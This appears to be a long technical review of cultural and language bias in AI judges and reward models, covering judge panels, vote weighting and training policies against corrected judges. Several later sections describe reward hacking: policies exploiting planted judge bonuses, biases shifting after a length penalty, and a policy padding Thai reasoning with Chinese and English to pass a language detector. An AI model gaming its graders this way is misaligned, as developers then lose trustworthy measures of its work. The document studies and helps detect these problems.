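The local majority may also favor something harmful. If survey respondents said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains replies defending those views. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept these replies and let developers decide what to do with them. After tuning, the policies' scores on gender equality barely changed on average, perhaps because Llama's earlier safety training limited the effect.

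Halpern and colleagues show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often. This can exclude a fringe view but not a harmful view that most people share. They also suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested questions, but warn that an apparently neutral answer can still frame the issue in a biased way.

A developer could instead use a safety judge with the same standards everywhere to reject unacceptable replies, then have the local reward model rank the rest. Local differences over tipping or how to address a friend's mother would affect the ranking, but the safety judge would reject a reply defending bribery before the ranking began. The developer would have to set the safety standards separately from the local preference data, because in some places those data would favor replies that the safety judge should reject.

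## Panels of judges from different languages and cultures

A developer who can't find one judge that is reliable in every language can combine several into a panel. The panel merges the judges' verdicts into one, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. This works less well the more mistakes the judges share.

### Four kinds of panel

| Panel | What differs between the judges | Mistakes that could cancel |
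|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training | One model's quirks |
| One model judging in several languages | The language of the text | Misreadings in one language |
| One model playing people from several cultures | The persona in the prompt | The model's default standards |
| Models built in different regions | Training data and developers | Gaps in knowledge of one region |

A panel of different models can draw on knowledge that one of them lacks, while translations and personas can only bring out what a single model has already learned.

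### Combining the verdicts

Suppose five judges grade a reply that tells a visitor to Tokyo to leave a 20% tip. Four give it 5, 5, 4 and 4, and the fifth, built in Japan, gives it 1. The developer accepts replies that score 3 or more.

| Rule | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accept, 4 to 1 | Most judges are right and they don't share mistakes |
| Average | Accept, 3.8 | Judges use the scale in the same way and their errors cancel |
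| Weights by language, with half the weight on the Japanese judge | Reject, 2.75 | The developer knows which judge is best in Japanese |
| Report the split | 4 to 1 | Someone can look into the disagreement |

Reinforcement learning needs a single score, so a split among the judges can't be used directly to train a policy. The developer could ask native speakers about the cases where the judges disagree or leave those cases out of training.

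### What averaging removes

Let s² be the variance of each judge's errors and r the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of the average of n judges is then

s² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the judges' errors are independent (r = 0), the average of five judges' scores has a fifth of the error variance of a single judge's score. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the average has 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68% of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 60%.

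Averaging scores doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. Suppose each judge overrates Hindi by half a point and its other errors have a standard deviation of half a point. The mean squared error of one judge is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. For the average of five judges whose other errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6, it is 0.25 + 0.17 = 0.42, most of which is the shared bias.

AI judges share some language biases. A panel of the four that Zhou and colleagues tested would still favor Hindi over English by almost half a point. In the Arabic study by Abdoli and colleagues, four of the five judges were too generous. Averaging all five would leave a bias of roughly 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 alone had almost none.

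### How many votes a panel is worth

The variance formula can also express a panel's size as an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation r among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one English sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

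Choosing judges from different companies didn't make them independent. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Ambiguous questions explain only a little of this, because the panel was worth just 2.67 independent votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

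The panel was also less accurate than its best member. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the majority vote was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. But finding the best judge requires labeled examples, which a developer working in Telugu may not have.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts outperformed each of its members at checking labels for products sold online, even though correlated errors made it equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, a panel of five is equivalent to 1.6 independent votes if its judges share a family and 2.1 if they come from different families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model.

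### Panels of different models outside English

Fu and Liu tested whether a panel would reduce the inconsistency they had found between languages. They took the majority verdict of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B and measured its kappa across languages. The table compares the panel's kappa with those of its least and most consistent members.

| Task | Yes-or-no verdicts: members | Panel | Grades: members | Panel |
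|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 0.10 to 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Translation | 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 to 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 to 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Summarization | 0.23 to 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.29 |

Fu and Liu compare the panel only with its worst member, whose kappa it beats by up to 0.25. The panel beats its best member in two of the ten cases, and its average kappa across all ten is 0.242, the same as Qwen's alone. Using the panel therefore protects a developer from choosing a less consistent judge, such as Llama. Kappa measures only consistency, so these results don't show whether the panel's verdicts were more accurate.

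*SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) compared a panel of AI judges with human judges. One native linguist for each of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese chose between pairs of replies, with ties allowed. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded the same replies. The panel's combined verdict matched the linguists' 65.7% of the time, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4o alone. The panel did better than GPT-4o in Thai and Vietnamese but slightly worse in Indonesian (66.2% against 67.3%). With 600 votes per language, differences this small could be due to chance.

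None of those six judges was built in Southeast Asia. Similarly, *Palm* (2025) averaged the scores that GPT-4o, Command R+ and Qwen 2.5 72B gave to Arabic answers, and none of these models was built mainly for Arabic. Their scores agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect agreement). But judges could also agree because they have the same gaps in their knowledge of Arab culture.

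### One judge voting in several languages

A developer with only one good model can translate each item into several languages, have the model judge every version, and take the majority verdict. Fu and Lu used this as a baseline for their method of showing a judge its own disagreements, again with Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge.

| Test | One verdict | Vote across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wino-X (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.0% | 50.4% |
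| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% |
| Wino-X translations | 49.0% | 50.2% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.2% | 57.1% |

Voting raised accuracy by about 1 point on four tests, but accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on Wino-X and XCOPA. The drop on Wino-X may come from translating pronouns. One item says that a bag ripped when a boy put a toy in it "because it was too flimsy", and the judge has to decide whether "it" means the bag or the toy. German pronouns must match the gender of the noun they refer to, so a translator that misunderstands the sentence can use the pronoun that points to the wrong answer. Pronouns don't explain the drop on XCOPA, which more likely comes from poor translations into languages such as Quechua.

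Fu and Lu argue that verdicts in different languages still contain useful information, because the chance that at least one is right rises as they add more languages. This is weak evidence when verdicts are yes-or-no, because four coin tosses would also include at least one right answer 94% of the time, with no way to tell which one was right.

### One model playing several people

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of personas to decide whether an answer favors one culture. Each judge reads a description of a person and labels the answer as unbiased, Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern or other. The most common label becomes the panel's decision.

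Results can depend heavily on which model is the judge. When eight models labeled the same English answers by GPT-4o, Llama 70B called 10% of them unbiased and GLM-4 called 99% unbiased. The persona panel called 69% unbiased.

But that figure depends partly on the voting rule. If two of five judges see no bias and the other three each see a different one (Western, East Asian and African), the panel's verdict is "unbiased", although most judges saw a bias. Ties also go to "unbiased". It would be better for the judges to vote first on whether there is a bias and then on which one. The paper doesn't compare the panel's labels with human ones, so the panel's 69% may be no closer to the truth than either extreme.

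The personas are also very specific. The paper represents the West with a 29-year-old city planner in Amsterdam and East Asia with a 22-year-old computer science student from Guangzhou. A retired farmer in either region might have different views.

Comparisons of personas with real people have had mixed results. The personas in Lee and colleagues' image study brought judges closer to annotators from the matching culture, though the judges still rarely gave low ratings. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested personas of two experts, based on their doctoral theses, in simulated debates over how to label utterances. The debates matched the real experts' conclusions 47.6% of the time with personas and 52.1% without. On 110 utterances where the two personas disagreed, the debates matched the experts 21.8% of the time.

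*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests a reason for such results. Estimating a group's average opinion is easier for a model than simulating individual members, which requires reproducing the group's whole range of opinion. A developer might therefore get better results by asking one judge how Koreans would rate a reply on average than by simulating five Koreans and counting their votes.

### Judges built in different regions

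Lee and colleagues also test whether a judge is better at judging its own culture. Three of the six judges were American (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three were Chinese (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The five American and five Chinese annotators were all familiar with both cultures, yet their average ratings differed by 1.77 points on a 5-point scale. The table gives the judges' average error on Chinese images.

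| Judges | Compared with Chinese annotators | Compared with American annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Built in the United States | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Built in China | 0.88 | 1.92 |

Both groups of judges were much closer to the Chinese annotators, who tended to give higher ratings. The Chinese judges were slightly better at predicting Chinese taste, but the American judges had no such advantage on American images. With the best prompt for each judge, the Chinese GLM-5 came closest to the American annotators on those images, with an error of 0.59 versus 0.61 for Claude.

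A panel of three American and three Chinese judges would therefore look balanced but would not be. Voting could even make the judges' shared fault worse. When personas are not counted separately, the judges gave a low rating to between 10% and 24% of the images that Americans rated 2 or lower. If five judges each did so 24% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would do so only 9% of the time.

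Regional models were more useful in a test of etiquette. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries, each with the relevant local norm, and asked whether the characters had followed it. The seven models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and included the Korean EXAONE, the Chinese Yi and InternLM, and SeaLLM, built for Southeast Asia. Each model gave an answer, commented on the other's and answered again. If they still disagreed, the larger Gemma 2 27B decided.

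Accuracy rose from about 67% for single models to 76.3% for the pairs, but Gemma 2 27B scored 79.2% on its own. The best debating pair, the small Gemma 2 with Aya, reached 79.7% and was more even across cultures. Its accuracy in the average cultural group was 99.4% of its accuracy in English-speaking countries, compared with 96.4% for Gemma 2 27B. The most accurate pair that included a regional model, Gemma 2 with EXAONE, reached 80.4% when each model could choose to review its own answer instead of commenting on the other's. The study used only 30 to 40 stories per country, too few to support strong conclusions about any one country.

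In Arabic, regional and general models make different mistakes, which is a reason to mix them. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) reports 29,214 ratings of replies to sensitive questions, collected from native speakers in Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 out of 5, and Fanar 2.0, a model built in Qatar, averaged 3.83. When raters gave Gemini a low score, they cited a secular or Western framing 28% of the time and a factual or scriptural error 6% of the time. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%.

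These models were writing replies, but if they make the same mistakes when judging them, their errors should be weakly correlated, which is what a panel needs. A developer could also divide the work, with Fanar judging the framing and Gemini checking the quotations. But a prompt may be enough, since one sentence telling Gemini to answer from Arab cultural norms raised its score to 4.57, above every Arabic model's. No published study appears to have compared a panel that includes Arabic or Indian judges with native speakers' verdicts on chatbot replies.

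### The cost of more judges

Five judges of equal price cost five times as much as one. With 10,000 prompts and eight replies to each, every pass through the data requires 400,000 judgments instead of 80,000. The judges can run in parallel, so the panel takes only as long as its slowest judge. Voting across languages adds the cost of translating each reply.

A small panel provides most of the benefit of a larger one. In Kohli's test, five judges were worth 1.96 votes and nine were worth 2.18. For yes-or-no verdicts, a developer can also call two judges first and a third only if they disagree, which gives the same result as a majority vote of three. If the first two disagree 20% of the time, this takes an average of 2.2 judgments instead of 3.

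One stronger judge might be a better use of computation than a debate between two smaller ones. In Ki and colleagues' study, a debate takes six calls to models of about 8 billion parameters. If all calls are equally long, that is nearly twice the computation of one call to the 27-billion-parameter model, which was more accurate than most of the debating pairs.

Another alternative is to train one judge on the ratings of a human panel. Altinisik and colleagues did this with their Arabic ratings, which took about 2,000 hours to collect. On replies from models not seen in training, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the average of three raters, compared with 0.66 between a single rater's scores and the average of the other two. Once trained, the judge needs only one call per score.

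### Who should outvote whom

A majority vote can overrule the only reliable judge when the right answer varies by place. Suppose four of five judges apply American customs to questions about tipping in Tokyo and are right 10% of the time, while the fifth is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 5% of the time.

Weights can fix this. For independent judges giving yes-or-no verdicts, with both answers equally likely, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is

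weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The better judge should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones, whose weights total 2.0. If the weaker judges share mistakes, they should count for even less. Weighting helped little in Kohli's study because the nine judges had similar accuracy, which wouldn't be true here.

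The weights have to come from local labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a study of Indian languages in which an AI judge agreed very little with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, so a weight measured in Hindi could be badly wrong for Bengali. Small samples also give unreliable weights. If a judge gets 70 of 100 test questions right, its correct weight could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.3.

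Weights also need to depend on the subject. A judge built in Japan may be the most accurate of the five on tipping in Tokyo but the least accurate on algebra, so giving it half the vote on every Japanese reply would make the panel worse at mathematics. The developer has to separate local questions from universal ones before setting the weights.

When judges disagree on questions of taste or values, accuracy can't be used to decide between them. If a panel has three American judges and two Chinese ones, the majority reflects which judges the developer chose. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of people separately. A developer could also keep a separate score for each group in training, much as a reward model with a locale input does.

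Averaging scores can hide disagreement even within a regional panel. On the most contested Arabic questions, some of Altinisik and colleagues' raters gave a reply 1 and others gave it 5, and both groups had coherent reasons. The average is close to 3, which on their scale means "neutral or context-dependent", although neither group was neutral.

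## What happens when a model is trained against the corrected judge

Most tests of corrected judges use existing replies. In training, the judge scores new replies from a policy that is continually updated to raise those scores. If the correction leaves a small bias, the policy may learn to exploit it, raising its scores without improving its replies. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### How training magnifies a small bias

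Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, with strength β, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the judge's score. For two replies to the same prompt, full training therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(score difference / β).

Suppose a corrected judge still gives 0.1 points more to replies that name the user's country than to equally good replies that don't. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds that a reply names the country by exp(2), or about 7.4. If 10% of the policy's replies named the country before training, 45% would afterward. The table gives the factor for other values.

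| Leftover preference | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 1.6 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 0.1 points | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 0.2 points | 7.4 | 55 | 22,026 |

GRPO can also magnify a bias by dividing by the spread of scores in each group. If four replies are equally good but two name the country, the judge might score them 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1. GRPO then gives them advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if the bias were a full point. As a policy improves and its replies become more alike in quality, any leftover bias can make up more of the training signal.

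A constant offset in the judge's scores for Hindi still cancels when a group of Hindi replies are compared with each other. The remaining concern is bias between replies in the same language, such as higher scores for translated phrasing or stock local references.

Real training runs may stop well short of the formula's optimum because they last a limited number of steps and the policy can only learn from replies it generates.

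### A policy trained against an improved judge

The most direct evidence comes from Whitehouse and colleagues, who trained a policy using a judge they had trained on MENLO's labels. The judge and the policy both started as Qwen3-4B. They left out questions about local facts, where the judge was still weak, and used 3,000 prompts about fluency, tone and localized tone. The policy wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the judge graded them in pairs. A reply's reward was its average grade across those pairs.

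Three other AI judges then compared the trained policy with the original on 1,398 test prompts. Human raters made the same comparison for ten language varieties with plenty of text, including German, Hindi and Thai. The table shows how often each rater preferred the trained policy or the original, and the average grades on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rater | Varieties | Preferred trained | Preferred original | Grade, before → after |
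|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9% | 11.3% | 3.21 → 4.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5% | 21.9% | 3.44 → 4.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on MENLO | 47 | 63.9% | 9.2% | 3.01 → 3.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on MENLO | 10 | 69.7% | 9.6% | 3.36 → 4.22 |
| People | 10 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 3.31 → 3.67 |

People agreed that training had helped, but their ratings rose by 0.36 points, compared with 0.86 for the AI judge's. They preferred the original policy in more than a third of comparisons.

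The AI judge gave the original policy an average grade of 3.36, close to the human graders' 3.31, but it graded the trained policy's replies about half a point too high. A fixed test would have missed this error because it appeared only after training.

Llama 4 Scout was trained on the same human labels as the judge that supplied the rewards, so the two may favor similar responses. That can't fully explain the gains measured with Llama 4 Scout, because the gains were at least as large across all 47 varieties when measured with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which hadn't been trained on those labels.

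One possible explanation is that AI judges reward a caricature of native style, as Whitehouse and colleagues suspect. A policy trained against such judges might use more slang, idioms and local references than a native speaker would. The grades and win rates don't show whether the policy learned to write that way, but counting idioms and local references before and after training would help test it.

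The experiment also doesn't show how much the correction helped, because it compares the trained policy with the original rather than with one trained against the uncorrected judge. It excludes questions about local facts, so it can't show whether the policy began inventing authentic-sounding local details. The human ratings don't cover low-resource languages, where the judge's errors may be worse.

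### What a cultural test predicts

Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB test of cultural judgment, trained policies against 17 reward models to see whether CARB scores predict the results. They trained each policy from Tulu 3 8B, a model based on Llama 3.1, using GRPO on 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. GPT-4o then graded the policies' answers to two sets of cultural questions.

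The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' grades, while their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. The second figure depends heavily on one reward model whose M-RewardBench accuracy was 31%, so far below chance that it may be an error. Without that model, M-RewardBench scores explained about 35% of the variation on one set of questions and 23% on the other, while CARB scores explained about two thirds on both.

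CARB scores also predicted best-of-16 results better than M-RewardBench scores did. Zhang and colleagues used 20 reward models to pick replies from four policies on three tests. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks averaged 0.66 for CARB and 0.27 for M-RewardBench.

These results are a good reason to test cultural judgment before choosing a reward model. They don't show whether a correction still holds after training, because none of the 17 models had been corrected with Think-as-Locals, the team's own remedy.

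In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, again without that remedy. The training reward peaked near step 100 and then fell, as did the score on separate cultural questions. The policy's word choices also became more random from about step 50.

Unstable training explains this collapse at least as well as reward hacking, the explanation Zhang and colleagues give. A policy that exploits a judge normally keeps raising the judge's score while quality falls, but here both fell. A matching run with the Think-as-Locals judge would show whether the correction prevents the collapse.

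### Which biases a policy finds

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the reward to study how policies discover them. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. One judge graded each reply against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 points if the reply had a chosen feature. The feature could be certain words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise of the reply itself. The team also recorded the grade without the bonus, so they could see when the policy began raising its bonus at the expense of the task.

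The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between steps 68 and 478. Its real performance suffered, and on a health test, policies that had exploited a planted bias scored between 36.1 and 44.4, compared with 47.4 for the policy trained without one.

The starting point depended on whether the feature already tended to appear in good replies. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio:

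odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful replies / odds of the feature in unsuccessful replies

A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful replies. The table shows the results for following instructions.

| Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

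When a feature the judge favors often accompanies good replies, training reinforces both together, so the feature becomes more common and the policy soon learns that it earns a bonus. If the feature usually appears in bad replies, the bonus has to outweigh the lower grades those replies receive.

The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings in instruction-following tasks or the bonus for the fixed format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that it wrote such replies too rarely to discover the bonuses. Even after discovery, a feature that is harder to produce is learned more slowly. When directly asked to use the fixed format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and it adopted the format more slowly in training.

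None of these biases concerned language or culture, but the pattern suggests which leftover biases a policy is likely to find. Good answers to cultural questions often contain local references, so a policy would probably find the judge's leftover preference for them early, but it might never find a preference for a dialect it doesn't write. A bonus of 0.5 is also large, and a policy could take longer to find a smaller one.

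### When a correction moves the bias

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when a developer removes one bias from a judge, the policy may exploit another bias that accompanies it.

One experiment tested a length penalty by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a reward model. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a reply, and each setting had four runs.

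| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so anyone using that test alone would have missed the damage. The policies trained without a penalty were about as confident and accurate as the starting model, so the penalty caused the decline.

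Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favor confident replies. But the rise in confidence is small. Shorter replies may also have left the policy less room to work out an answer, which would lower accuracy even if it exploited the same bias as before.

They also prove that no test on fixed replies can reliably tell whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it. In the proof, the judge's score is the sum of three traits, which could be length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The traits are unrelated in the test data but may be related in the policy's own replies. With normally distributed traits, removing length from the score has these effects after training:

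change in average confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

change in average quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

The covariance (cov) is positive when two traits tend to rise together in the starting policy's replies. The table shows the four cases in the proof, with β = 1.

| cov(length, confidence) | cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
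| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Just above 0 | −0.5 | Slightly negative | Bias moved |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrected |

The four cases share the same judge, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting policy. Any result calculated from the test data must therefore be the same in all four, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. The label "bias moved" is broad because Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another irrelevant trait, including the fall in confidence in the third case.

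A developer can partly get around the theorem by drawing test replies from the starting policy and weighting each one by exp(score / β) to estimate the effect of training. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes replies that the starting policy almost never wrote.

Averages over many prompts can also hide a bias within individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models now favored shorter replies on one test. GRPO and best-of-N both compare replies to the same prompt, so this new bias would have affected the policy.

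A survey of 30 published works on correcting language and cultural bias in reward models and AI judges found none that reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved to another trait. Twelve showed an improvement in trained or selected replies but didn't report what happened to a stated set of other traits. DIBJudge's tests on fixed texts can't rule out such a shift either.

The experiments concern length, confidence and flattery, so applying their results to language bias is an inference. For example, a judge trained to ignore translated phrasing might still favor formality, and a policy trained against it could then drift toward stiff, textbook Japanese.

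Centering the Hindi scores can't change what a policy that writes only Hindi learns, but scaling them can magnify any remaining bias. Doubling their spread has the same effect as halving β, and raises the factor of 7.4 in the earlier example to 55. GRPO avoids this particular problem by dividing by the spread.

### Errors that depend on how the policy writes

*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) describes a language bias that a fixed test missed. The grader was a program that accepted a mathematics answer only if it exactly matched the reference. On a fixed set of answers in many formats, its error rate was about 71% in each of English, Japanese and Chinese. Of the correct answers Qwen3-8B wrote, it rejected 64% in Japanese, 12% in English and 7% in Chinese.

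Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers had angle brackets around the number. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B formatted their answers differently, and the grader rejected their English answers most often. The bias therefore depended on both the grader and the policy, so testing the grader alone could not show which language's answers would be rejected most often.

In the same study, GRPO with this grader raised the policy's true accuracy from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the gap in grading errors between the best and worst languages widened from 41.7 to 50.0 percentage points. The test had only 17 prompts and 68 answers, so the wider gap represents about two more errors in one language. A more accurate policy also produces more correct answers that the grader can wrongly reject. This is weak evidence that the bias grew, but there is no sign that training reduced it.

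The policy may not learn to drop the brackets, because if the grader rejects every correct answer in a group, all the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. Zhou and colleagues saw an extreme case in which a policy trained on one language received identical scores within every group at all five recorded steps. In a separate test, asking Qwen3-8B for a plain number reduced the gap between languages to about 1 point.

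An exact-match program is much cruder than a learned judge, so this result doesn't show how a corrected judge's language bias would change. MENLO's averages don't show it either, because an average can show that a judge has become too generous overall but not which languages it favors.

A policy can also learn to pass an automatic language check without writing fully in the required language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran M-Thinker, an earlier method for training models to reason in the user's language. M-Thinker gives one reward when a detector identifies the whole response as being in the right language, and another when a stronger AI judge finds that the reasoning matches good English reasoning. The policy learned to fill its Thai reasoning with Chinese and English words while keeping enough Thai to pass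 the detector.

The problem appears when answers must both be correct and have enough reasoning steps in the user's language. The table shows how often answers met this stricter standard.

| Training method | At least 80% of steps | At least 95% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker (detector and AI judge) | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Detector without the AI judge | 31.6% | 27.2% |
| Method proposed by Wang, Liu and colleagues | 37.9% | 34.3% |

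Wang and colleagues interpret their own rerun of a competing method as showing that the policy was exploiting the detector. The second row supports this interpretation, since a similar detector caused less trouble without a judge that rewarded English-style reasoning. Their own method checks each line separately and raises the share of lines that must pass during training. This makes the exploit harder but not impossible, because a policy could still mix languages within a line.

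### Reward models in ensembles

An older defense is to train the policy against several reward models (an ensemble) at once. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Combining reward models, like using a panel of judges, doesn't remove a bias they all share. If only one of five reward models overrates stock local references by 0.1 points, averaging their scores lowers the factor from 7.4 to 1.5 at β = 0.05. If all five do, the factor stays at 7.4, and using the lowest score wouldn't help either.

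### A test for a corrected judge

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on replies from policies that have trained with it, and tracking traits the correction didn't target. A test for language and cultural bias could work like this:

1. Choose at least four locales, including one with a low-resource language and two that share a language, such as Mexico and Spain. Native speakers write 200 new prompts for each, half about local matters and half with universal answers.
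2. List the traits to track, such as length, words from other languages, translated phrasing, level of politeness, local references, stated confidence and flattery.
3. Before any training, have the starting policy write 64 replies to each prompt. Let the original and corrected judges pick the best of 4, 16 and 64. If a trait becomes more common as the number of replies rises, the judge favors that trait or something that accompanies it.
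4. Train one policy against the original judge and another against the corrected one, with the same prompts, β and number of steps. Repeat both with several random seeds and with a starting model from another developer. The runs should last as long as the real one will, since some planted biases took more than 400 steps to emerge.
5. At several points in training, measure the traits again and retest the judge on the policy's latest replies. Checked translations of those replies reveal score offsets, and native speakers' choices between replies reveal ranking errors.
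6. Have three native speakers compare the two trained policies' replies to each prompt without knowing which policy wrote them.

The correction passes in a locale if people prefer the policy trained with it and the judge's estimate of the improvement is close to theirs. The developer should also look for traits that became more common without making replies better. Each locale should be evaluated separately, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Passing shows only that the bias didn't move to one of the traits on the list.

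At the earlier estimates of ten minutes per comparison and $9.75 an hour, the last step takes 100 hours and costs $975 per locale. If the policy trained with the corrected judge has a true win rate of 60%, 200 prompts give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MENLO's trained policy won 61% of the human comparisons that weren't ties, but its opponent was an untrained policy. Two trained policies will probably be closer, and detecting a 55% win rate would take about 800 prompts per locale.
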